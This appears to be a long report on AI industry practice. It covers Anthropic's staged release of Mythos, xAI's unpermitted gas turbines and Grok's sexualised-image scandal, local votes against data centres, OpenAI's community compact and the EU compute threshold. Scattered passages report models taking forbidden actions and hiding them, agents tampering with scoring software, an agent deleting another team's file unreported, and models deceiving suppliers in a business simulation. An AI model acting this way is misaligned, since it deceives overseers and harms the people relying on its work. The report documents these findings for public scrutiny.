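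Staged access gives defenders time. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If attackers had the same model, an organisation that took a week to install updates would be exposed for nearly all of that week. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, so the head start is short.

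Defenders outside the programme have to wait, however. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but by early June it had offered Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations. The delay may have done less harm than it seems. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. More users would have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed in shared open-source software. But the wait did harm organisations that maintain their own code, because they could have fixed the flaws they found.

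The company also decides who benefits first. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute and could secure their own products before smaller competitors. One argument for starting with them is security, since a flaw in their software can affect hundreds of millions of people. But this still gives a private company a great deal of discretion, and government involvement does not remove the problem if officials can favour or punish particular firms. Published criteria and a way to appeal would help more.

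Delaying a release also means losing revenue. Anthropic sold no general access to a Mythos-class model for two months, and it says keeping customers' data for 30 days has commercial costs too. A company with slower sales or a closer rival would find the delay harder to accept. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and begins its answer with economics. Fable is less dangerous than Mythos as long as its classifiers work, so the release was defensible, but Anthropic also had strong financial reasons to believe the classifiers worked.

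Staged access works best when dangerous requests are easy to separate from the rest. This is difficult in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. It is harder in biology, where Anthropic at first had to block most of the subject. Vetting customers does little to stop a model from acting against its instructions, since it can also do so when used by vetted customers or the company's own staff.

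### What a release rule misses

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement and the same day it replaced its scaling policy. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review first, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

The system card says Anthropic later found that its models had, on rare occasions, taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. Late in the evaluation process, the company also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and put too much trust in the monitoring of the model's reasoning. A day's review was very short for a model that Anthropic then kept from the public for safety reasons.

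A rule that applies only at release would not have covered those six weeks. It also would not have covered the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. Anthropic's November pause in general releases has the same limit, since holding a model back from customers does not by itself stop employees from using it. For Astra, OpenAI required alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could use the model as a coding agent.

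Risks can also change after launch. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that responds only when prompted, even though the underlying model is the same. A company that reviews each model only before its first release could introduce such a product without another review.

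## xAI's data centres in Memphis and the release of Grok's image tools

xAI was founded in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and tried to catch up by building faster than they did. At its data centres in and near Memphis, Tennessee, it ran gas turbines before it had air permits for them. In the last days of 2025, people began using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of strangers on a huge scale, and the company restricted the tool in stages as governments objected.

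### The first Memphis site

In 2024 xAI converted a disused appliance factory in south-west Memphis into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. xAI says this took 122 days, and that doubling the number of chips took another 92. Large data centres usually take years to build, partly because of the wait for electricity. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers while the local utility prepared a bigger connection. The county health department, which enforces air pollution rules, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit.

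In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, totalling about 420 megawatts. The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, a historically Black community that already had heavy industry around it. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. About two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 megawatts. By then xAI had used the site to train Grok 3 and had released the model, so it had gained most of what it wanted from starting early.

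### The power plant in Southaven

The company repeated the method on a larger scale for Colossus 2. Its chips are in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, and its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable.

A company normally gets an air permit before construction. It estimates its emissions, the regulator sets limits and pollution controls, and the public can comment. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need permits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator considered each turbine mobile because it sat on a trailer, and temporary because it would stay for less than 12 months.

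In its April 2026 lawsuit, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. By July, state regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. The earlier count may have missed some turbines, but the company evidently did not scale back the plant after the lawsuit.

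Residents of Colonial Hills, the neighbourhood beside it, hear a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle. Taylor Logsdon, who bought a house there for $79,000 about 11 years ago, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doubts the family could afford to move.

By the complaint's estimate, the 27 turbines could release about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant's growth could explain the whole difference, since 1,775 megawatts would produce about 6,100 tons at the complaint's rate per megawatt.

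The NAACP wants a court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day for each of the 27 turbines, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10–12 million in revenue a year per megawatt, or $14–16 million a day for 495 megawatts. Profit would be lower, and a site used mainly for training earns nothing until the model goes on sale. Even so, a company that expected to pay the full penalty might still choose to start early, and an order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent.

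### The court case and the permit

The federal Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such suits "an essential backstop" when regulators fail to act. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, but the description fits this case well because the state regulator had approved the exemption and was unlikely to act against it.

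The federal government sided with xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The department also said that national security and US progress in AI would suffer if Colossus 2 lost its power supply. The Pentagon's top official for digital technology and AI supported this in a sworn statement that described Grok as one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

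The national-security argument is stronger against an immediate shutdown than against the lawsuit as a whole, because a plant with pollution controls could still power Colossus 2. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the case. The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP that month, seeking a declaration that the department could end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

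On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted, and that lawsuits by citizen groups were constitutional. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the Act. xAI's best argument was that it had relied on what the state told it. Brown agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that the court was not bound by it. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

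After a hearing on 9 and 10 November, Mississippi's permit board upheld SpaceX's permit for a permanent power plant with 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, still faces possible penalties for the temporary plant.

### Millions of images in eleven days

xAI had bought the social network X in 2025 and built Grok into it. In late December X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any photograph posted on the site. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. Earlier "nudification" apps could make such images, but the user then had to find somewhere to share them. On X, one request did both.

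The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. A more cautious estimate by The New York Times, which counted only images of women, was 1.8 million over nine days.

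Neither figure is a count of victims, because the Center included people in swimwear or underwear and did not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had invented. Some people were also the target of many requests. Even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

X first blamed users, warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. It then restricted the tool twice.

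| Date in 2026 | New restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through Grok's account on X | Free use of the separate Grok app and website |
| 14 January | No user could have Grok on X edit real people into revealing clothing; X would also block such images by location where they were illegal | Similar edits in the separate app, which journalists could still make afterwards |

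In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform despite the January restrictions.

### What the authorities did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok the weekend after the first restriction. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in the second week of January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). British ministers said they would support Ofcom if it decided to block X.

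California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. The European Commission had already told X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Formal enforcement has moved much more slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in mid-October, nine months after opening it. In September it also warned the wider technology industry that companies had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

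The EU also amended its AI Act to ban AI nudification tools and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal began, which is quick for European legislation. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. Platform law mainly covers whether a site dealt properly with harmful content. The new ban applies to the tool that makes the content, so a company can no longer answer, as X did in early January, that whoever typed the request is responsible.

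### How xAI compares with its rivals

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July, down from a D in the previous edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine companies, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven experts graded the companies against fixed standards in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades.

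The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also found no procedure linking a breach of its capability thresholds to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI scored higher than Alibaba and Z.ai on its written safety framework and risk assessments but finished below both overall. It got an F for current harms, while the other two each got a C-.

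The index depends mostly on what companies publish, so it cannot easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and that probably lowered its score. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute's own politics, such as endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The evidence also includes xAI's partial signing of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. These weaknesses make small differences in score unreliable, but they can hardly explain the gap between xAI and the top three companies.

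Before the image scandal, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) had already reported that Grok 4 scored the lowest of eight companies' models on a Stanford test based on government regulations and company policies, with 0.40 out of 1. It also came last on content safety, with 0.51.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a newer comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

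| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | Stanford test, late 2025 | Runs with cheating, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.90 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.93 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.74 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 0.40 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, Grok 4.7 finished far behind the best models in Gray Swan's results. Google's two scores included one of the better results and the worst, which is a reason not to judge a company by a single model.

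Grok also looks less unusual in some other tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had three models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and all three deceived their suppliers. Grok hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

### Whether fast building and loose release have the same cause

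xAI's case for speed is partly commercial. A late entrant that waits years for a grid connection may never catch up, and at the end of 2025 xAI still had only about a third of OpenAI's computing power. The government's support in court adds a national argument, that the United States is better off with four capable suppliers than three. On the image tools, Elon Musk has long promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and he accused the critics in January of looking for an excuse for censorship. That is a reasonable objection to a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics. It does little to defend a tool that undressed strangers in public without asking them.

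xAI's decisions about the Memphis data centres and Grok's image tools look alike. In both cases, the company went ahead where nobody had firmly prohibited it and left other people to show that they were being harmed. The reviewers' finding that no procedure links test results to release decisions fits this pattern, as does the concentration of authority in Musk.

Fast building does not seem to cause careless releases in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both had more compute than xAI at the end of 2025 and scored much better on safety, while DeepSeek and Mistral had far less and scored worse. The image tool's weak safeguards also saved xAI little compute. Blocking requests to undress people takes a filter and some testing, and X introduced the second restriction within days of the first. A shortage of chips or time can explain why a company cuts short months of testing for weapons risks, but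 it does not explain well why a company would leave out a safeguard that takes so little work. A likelier cause of both the fast building and the weak safeguards is how xAI's leaders treat risks to other people, though that is an inference from a handful of decisions at one company.

### Which pressure worked, and how fast

xAI responded to the images with a restriction within 11 days and a stricter one within 16. The first came before Ofcom or California had opened an investigation, so publicity and threats must have prompted it. By the second, two countries had blocked Grok and both investigations had begun, and it is impossible to say which of these mattered most. No regulator had fined the company over the images by then.

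In Southaven, more than a year passed between the first turbines and the ruling that they were not exempt, and they kept running even after that. xAI had the support of the state regulator and the federal government, and each extra month of power was valuable. A block on Grok, by contrast, would have immediately cut xAI off from a whole country's users, and compliance required only a software change. People who object to a data centre have a better chance before construction, when they can still contest a permit or, in some places, put the project to a vote. The exemption in Southaven let xAI build before its neighbours had that chance.

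## Local votes against data centres and the companies' answer

On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on local measures about data centres, a chance xAI's neighbours in Southaven never had. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41 votes. Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity at future sites it owns and operates, and to give residents a say in how it builds them.

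### What people voted on

The count comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks US elections. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), in Newsweek, reported the same result.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
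| Banned large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Stopped development for six months | 3 | Maine 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Opposed data centres in a non-binding vote | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Refused rezoning, a new land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Rejected an extra review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota 1 |

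Several Ohio towns capped data centres at 25 megawatts. The cap allows a small business data centre but rules out anything on the scale of frontier training, since a one-gigawatt site is 40 times as large. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the vote concerned industrial projects in general, so the result did not clearly show support for data centres.

Some of the margins were wide. In Trenton, Ohio, a data centre ban passed by 80% to 20% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Around 80% of voters in Wilmington refused to rezone land for a $6 billion data centre. But in many of these places, residents had already organised against a specific project, so they are not a representative sample of the country.

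Elsewhere, a judge and a town clerk blocked opponents from getting a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a tax incentive for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

### Moratoria in towns and states

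Ohio already had 125 local moratoria before the election. State governments have been more cautious. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced temporary bans by May, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed one, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that communities then turned to ballot measures. An Ohio campaign to write a 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, but no such amendment was on the November ballot.

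Texas may matter more than all of these. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. OpenAI's first large Stargate site, part of its US building programme, is in Abilene, Texas. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on construction.

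### What residents object to

Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that anger over utility costs and pollution was common across the votes. Trapnell adds complaints about water, noise, the amount of land used and pressure on the grid. The evidence is better for some of these complaints than for others.

Noise and air pollution depend largely on how a site gets its power. The gas turbines in Southaven caused both. At a data centre supplied by the grid, the main local sources are cooling fans and backup generators, and the pollution from generating its power occurs elsewhere. Water use varies with the cooling system. Evaporative cooling consumes water continuously, while a closed loop recirculates the same water but often uses more electricity. Residents therefore need figures for their local site rather than a national average.

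The complaint about tax breaks is well founded. Indiana lets data centres receive tax benefits for up to 50 years and Wisconsin sets no time limit, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2025), a group that campaigns against corporate power. The group concedes that some places collect more property tax when a data centre is built on empty land. Ruddock cites a projected cost of close to $3.3 billion for Texas's sales tax exemption.

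Briefly's *Stargate is your friend, OpenAI tells locals near facilities* reported the complaint that data centres create few lasting jobs for local people. Building a data centre employs many more people than running one. OpenAI replies that regular hardware upgrades keep skilled workers and local suppliers busy. This is plausible, but a town can't judge the claim until it sees hiring figures for a site that has been running for several years.

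### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

Higher electricity bills affect people far from the site. A utility spreads the cost of its power stations and lines over its customers, and a very large new customer changes both the total cost and how it is divided.

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and peak demand of 4,000 megawatts, so it charges all customers $500,000 per megawatt. A million households account for half the demand, and each pays $1,000 a year towards fixed costs. A new data centre then adds 1,000 megawatts of demand. The plant and lines to serve it cost $900 million a year, because building now costs more than the old system did. Total costs rise to $2.9 billion, spread over 5,000 megawatts, and the rate rises to $580,000 per megawatt. The data centre pays $580 million of the added $900 million, and the other customers cover the remaining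 $320 million.

| Situation | Each household's share of fixed costs |
|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 |
| Data centre pays the same rate as everyone | $1,160 |
| Same rate, but the data centre is cancelled after the utility has built | $1,450 |
| Separate tariff that charges the data centre its full $900 million | $1,000 |
| Separate tariff with an 80% minimum payment, and the data centre is cancelled | $1,090 |

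Under a separate electricity tariff, data centres form their own customer class, pay what they cost to serve, and owe a minimum payment for years even if they use less power than they ordered. AEP, a large utility, has such a tariff in Ohio. Ohio State University (2026) has been following the legal arguments over data centres there.

A new load can also lower bills. If the utility had spare capacity and could serve the data centre for $300 million a year, the common rate would fall and each household would pay $920. Local disputes are therefore largely about how much the utility has to build. A tariff does not stop every increase, because where utilities buy power in a regional market, one very large buyer can push up the price for all of them. That raises household bills even if the data centre pays all its own costs.

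### OpenAI's compact

OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced the National Community Compact, a set of promises about the company's own sites, and the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of proposed rules for the whole industry, on 5 November. "Compute campus" is OpenAI's new name for a data centre. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, that a company can't solve a problem by renaming things.

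The promises are more substantial than the name suggests. The table follows their wording as reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), and the last column is an assessment of what could make each promise binding.

| What OpenAI promises | To whom | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A local compact for each site, with residents consulted while plans can change, a local contact and yearly reports | Residents | The town, if OpenAI signs the compact as a contract |
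| To pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure to serve it | Other electricity customers | The state utility commission, through a tariff |
| Financial assurances in case a project is delayed, reduced or cancelled | Other electricity customers | The utility or the commission, if it holds the money |
| A water plan, a preference for low-water cooling, and published water and electricity use | Residents | The town or state, through a permit |
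| Published construction plans, and independent noise studies before opening and every year after | Neighbours | The town, if it sets a noise limit |
| No non-disclosure agreements with public officials, with some exceptions | Officials and voters | Officials, who can refuse to sign |
| Published job forecasts, work with unions and trainers, and yearly hiring reports | Local workers | Nobody, unless a tax agreement sets a target |
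| Continuing investment in priorities that residents help choose | Residents | Nobody, until OpenAI agrees an amount |

The financial assurances are the most valuable new promise. In the example above, cancellation after construction was the worst outcome for households, and a deposit large enough to cover the utility's spending would prevent that loss. OpenAI has not promised to compensate people for higher prices in a regional market. It has promised to study noise and publish the results, which would give neighbours evidence but does not commit the company to reducing the noise.

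In its announcement, OpenAI says it will not use non-disclosure agreements with public officials, apart from narrow protections for security, trade secrets and other sensitive information. But Sataua reports that the compact only rules out requiring them "as a condition of discussions or negotiations". Under that wording, an official could still sign one voluntarily, and a small town hoping for a large investment may not feel free to refuse.

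The compact's largest gap is that it applies only to future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", while the company rents much of its capacity. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI is to lease an eight-gigawatt site that SB Energy will build, own and operate, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. That is more than four times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI has separately promised Ohio a compact and a yearly report on hiring, water, energy and community investment, but a leased site without such an agreement would have no commitments from OpenAI.

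In Georgia, OpenAI has committed $80 million beyond taxes to Effingham County over the life of a planned campus. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the money has already funded a $4.8 million grant for free school meals for 14,000 pupils, and that Georgia Power may cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. The site must therefore use at least a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $80 million is at most about 0.2% of the construction cost.

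The supply cut could be worth far more to residents than the grant, because it reduces what the utility must build for its busiest hours. BTW Media points out that the cut's value depends on how fast the load can fall, how long it can stay down, and who gives the signal. It also warns against adding to the $80 million the offer of up to $71 million in credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, because the county never receives those credits as cash.

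### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI argues in the blueprint that voluntary promises need government rules to back them. It asks state utility commissions to require financial protections from all large electricity customers, and proposes public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring, as well as limits on non-disclosure agreements. Governments would publish the terms of tax incentives, attach measurable commitments to them and recover the money if a developer did not meet those commitments. This last proposal would give towns a way to penalise developers, which the compact lacks.

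Some of the other requests mainly help companies that build data centres. OpenAI wants easier grid connections for sites that can reduce their consumption, and asks Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. The financial protections would also favour OpenAI and the big cloud companies, which could afford them more easily than a small developer, but they would still protect households and other customers. A utility commission can adopt the protections without granting the other requests.

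### Whether the vote caused it, and what rivals offer

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the compact as a response to the election, writing that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". The company also said it had been working on the pledges before the vote, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. Earlier documents support this. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) set out a version of the pledges in January, and in August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Greg Abbott, the Texas governor, offering to manage noise, traffic and land use and to disclose electricity and water use. A year of local opposition therefore explains the compact better than the election does.

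Slightly earlier, in January, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centres that covered new generation, transmission and grid upgrades, as The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) reported. This is better than a company's promise alone, because a rate set by a regulator stays in force if the company changes its mind. Anthropic made a similar commitment on electricity costs in February. Google promised on the same day as OpenAI's compact to cover electricity and grid costs at a planned $17 billion data centre in Wyoming.

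All four companies offer to pay for power, which is the complaint that money settles most easily. For a company short of computing capacity, a higher electricity bill does less harm than losing the site. Giving a town the right to refuse a data centre would be a much bigger concession, and none of these pledges includes it.

### Whether people are voting against AI

About 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their local area in a Gallup poll published in May, Rogelberg reports. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Some Gallup respondents may just want data centres built elsewhere. The Ohio result is harder to explain that way, because the question was about construction in general.

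Neither figure shows why people object. The measures are better evidence. They deal with land, megawatts, water and money, and Ballotpedia's descriptions of them contain nothing about how companies train or test models. Lehane thinks data centres have become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control of their future. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, would have good reason to read the results as support for AI safety. He instead said residents see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

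General distrust of AI probably adds to the opposition, since few people want to live beside a product they dislike. But a company could satisfy most of the stated complaints by keeping its data centre quiet and paying well for it, and still train any model it liked there.

### Slower, or somewhere else

Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects in the United States in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research group. November's votes put more projects in doubt. Trenton's organisers hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, though the ban will probably not affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby. Sunbury aimed its ban at another possible Amazon project, whose fate is unclear. In Janesville, Wisconsin, an $8 billion, 800-megawatt proposal would now need voters' approval (Ballotpedia, 2026).

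Rogelberg writes that the vote in Ashville, Ohio, blocked a campus already under construction. But Ballotpedia reports that residents struck down a summary of terms for the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX, which may not be enough to stop construction.

For a leading developer, losing one site means a short delay. Suppose a company has two gigawatts and triples its capacity every year, so it expects six gigawatts in twelve months. If it loses a site the size of Janesville's and can't replace it, it will have 5.2 gigawatts instead and, at the same rate of growth, will reach six about seven weeks late. Losing ten such sites in a year would be much more serious, as would a moratorium covering all of Texas.

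It is too early to trace a project from a town that refused it in November to one that accepted it, but Ohio suggests where companies will build. The state has 125 local moratoria, yet it also has the planned site in Pike County, which is ten times the size of Janesville's and partly on land controlled by the US Department of Energy. Companies are likely to prefer a few enormous sites where officials are willing over many smaller ones that anger the neighbours. If grid connections become harder to get, some may also install their own turbines, as xAI did, which would leave neighbours worse off.

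### Whether slower building makes AI safer

If a shortage of data centres lengthens the gap between two models from six months to eight, people outside the company get two more months before the second one arrives. Researchers can use that time to study the first model, software maintainers can repair the flaws it can find, and legislators can write rules.

A delayed data centre need change very little inside the company. If the company tests each model for four weeks, a delayed model still gets four weeks. It may get less attention than before, because safety teams would be competing for scarcer chips, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had already lost such a competition. Developers can also keep improving models through better methods while they wait for data centres to be built.

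The delay would also affect companies unevenly. A company whose data centres are already running keeps them, while a rival still looking for land has to wait, and nothing in the process favours the more careful company. A town council has no power to set conditions on how a model is tested and no staff who could check whether they were met. It can instead help with safety by insisting that companies publish each site's electricity use, which would give outsiders an independent way to estimate a company's compute.

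## The EU's duties for models above a training-compute threshold

The European Union can set conditions on how companies test their models. Its AI Act places the heaviest safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties took effect in August 2025 and apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, and by early December it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

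### What changes above the line

The Act covers all general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", or risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer must then:

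- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will;
- test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

A company usually knows the size of a training run before starting it, so the notice can fall due months before release.

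The threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert it to such a model. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised Anthropic over its abandoned promise to pause.

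### Working out a model's training compute

The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The table applies it to two invented models and two real ones.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Against the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, smaller | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Just below |
| Invented, larger | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |
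| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, and the formula counts only that part.

The smaller hypothetical model would exceed the threshold with about 11% more training text. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company reporting 9 × 10²⁴ might actually have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

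A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that. Ten thousand of them would take 29 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000, the number in xAI's first Memphis data centre, would take about three. When EU legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025, and training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold amount.

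### What the number misses

The formula covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Of its six operations per parameter for each token, two are used to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the model. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates an attempt, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from it, which takes about six more. The smaller hypothetical model is 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, so it would cross it after 1.25 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. Those operations count because the Act includes all the compute used to improve a model before release, including the compute for making synthetic data.

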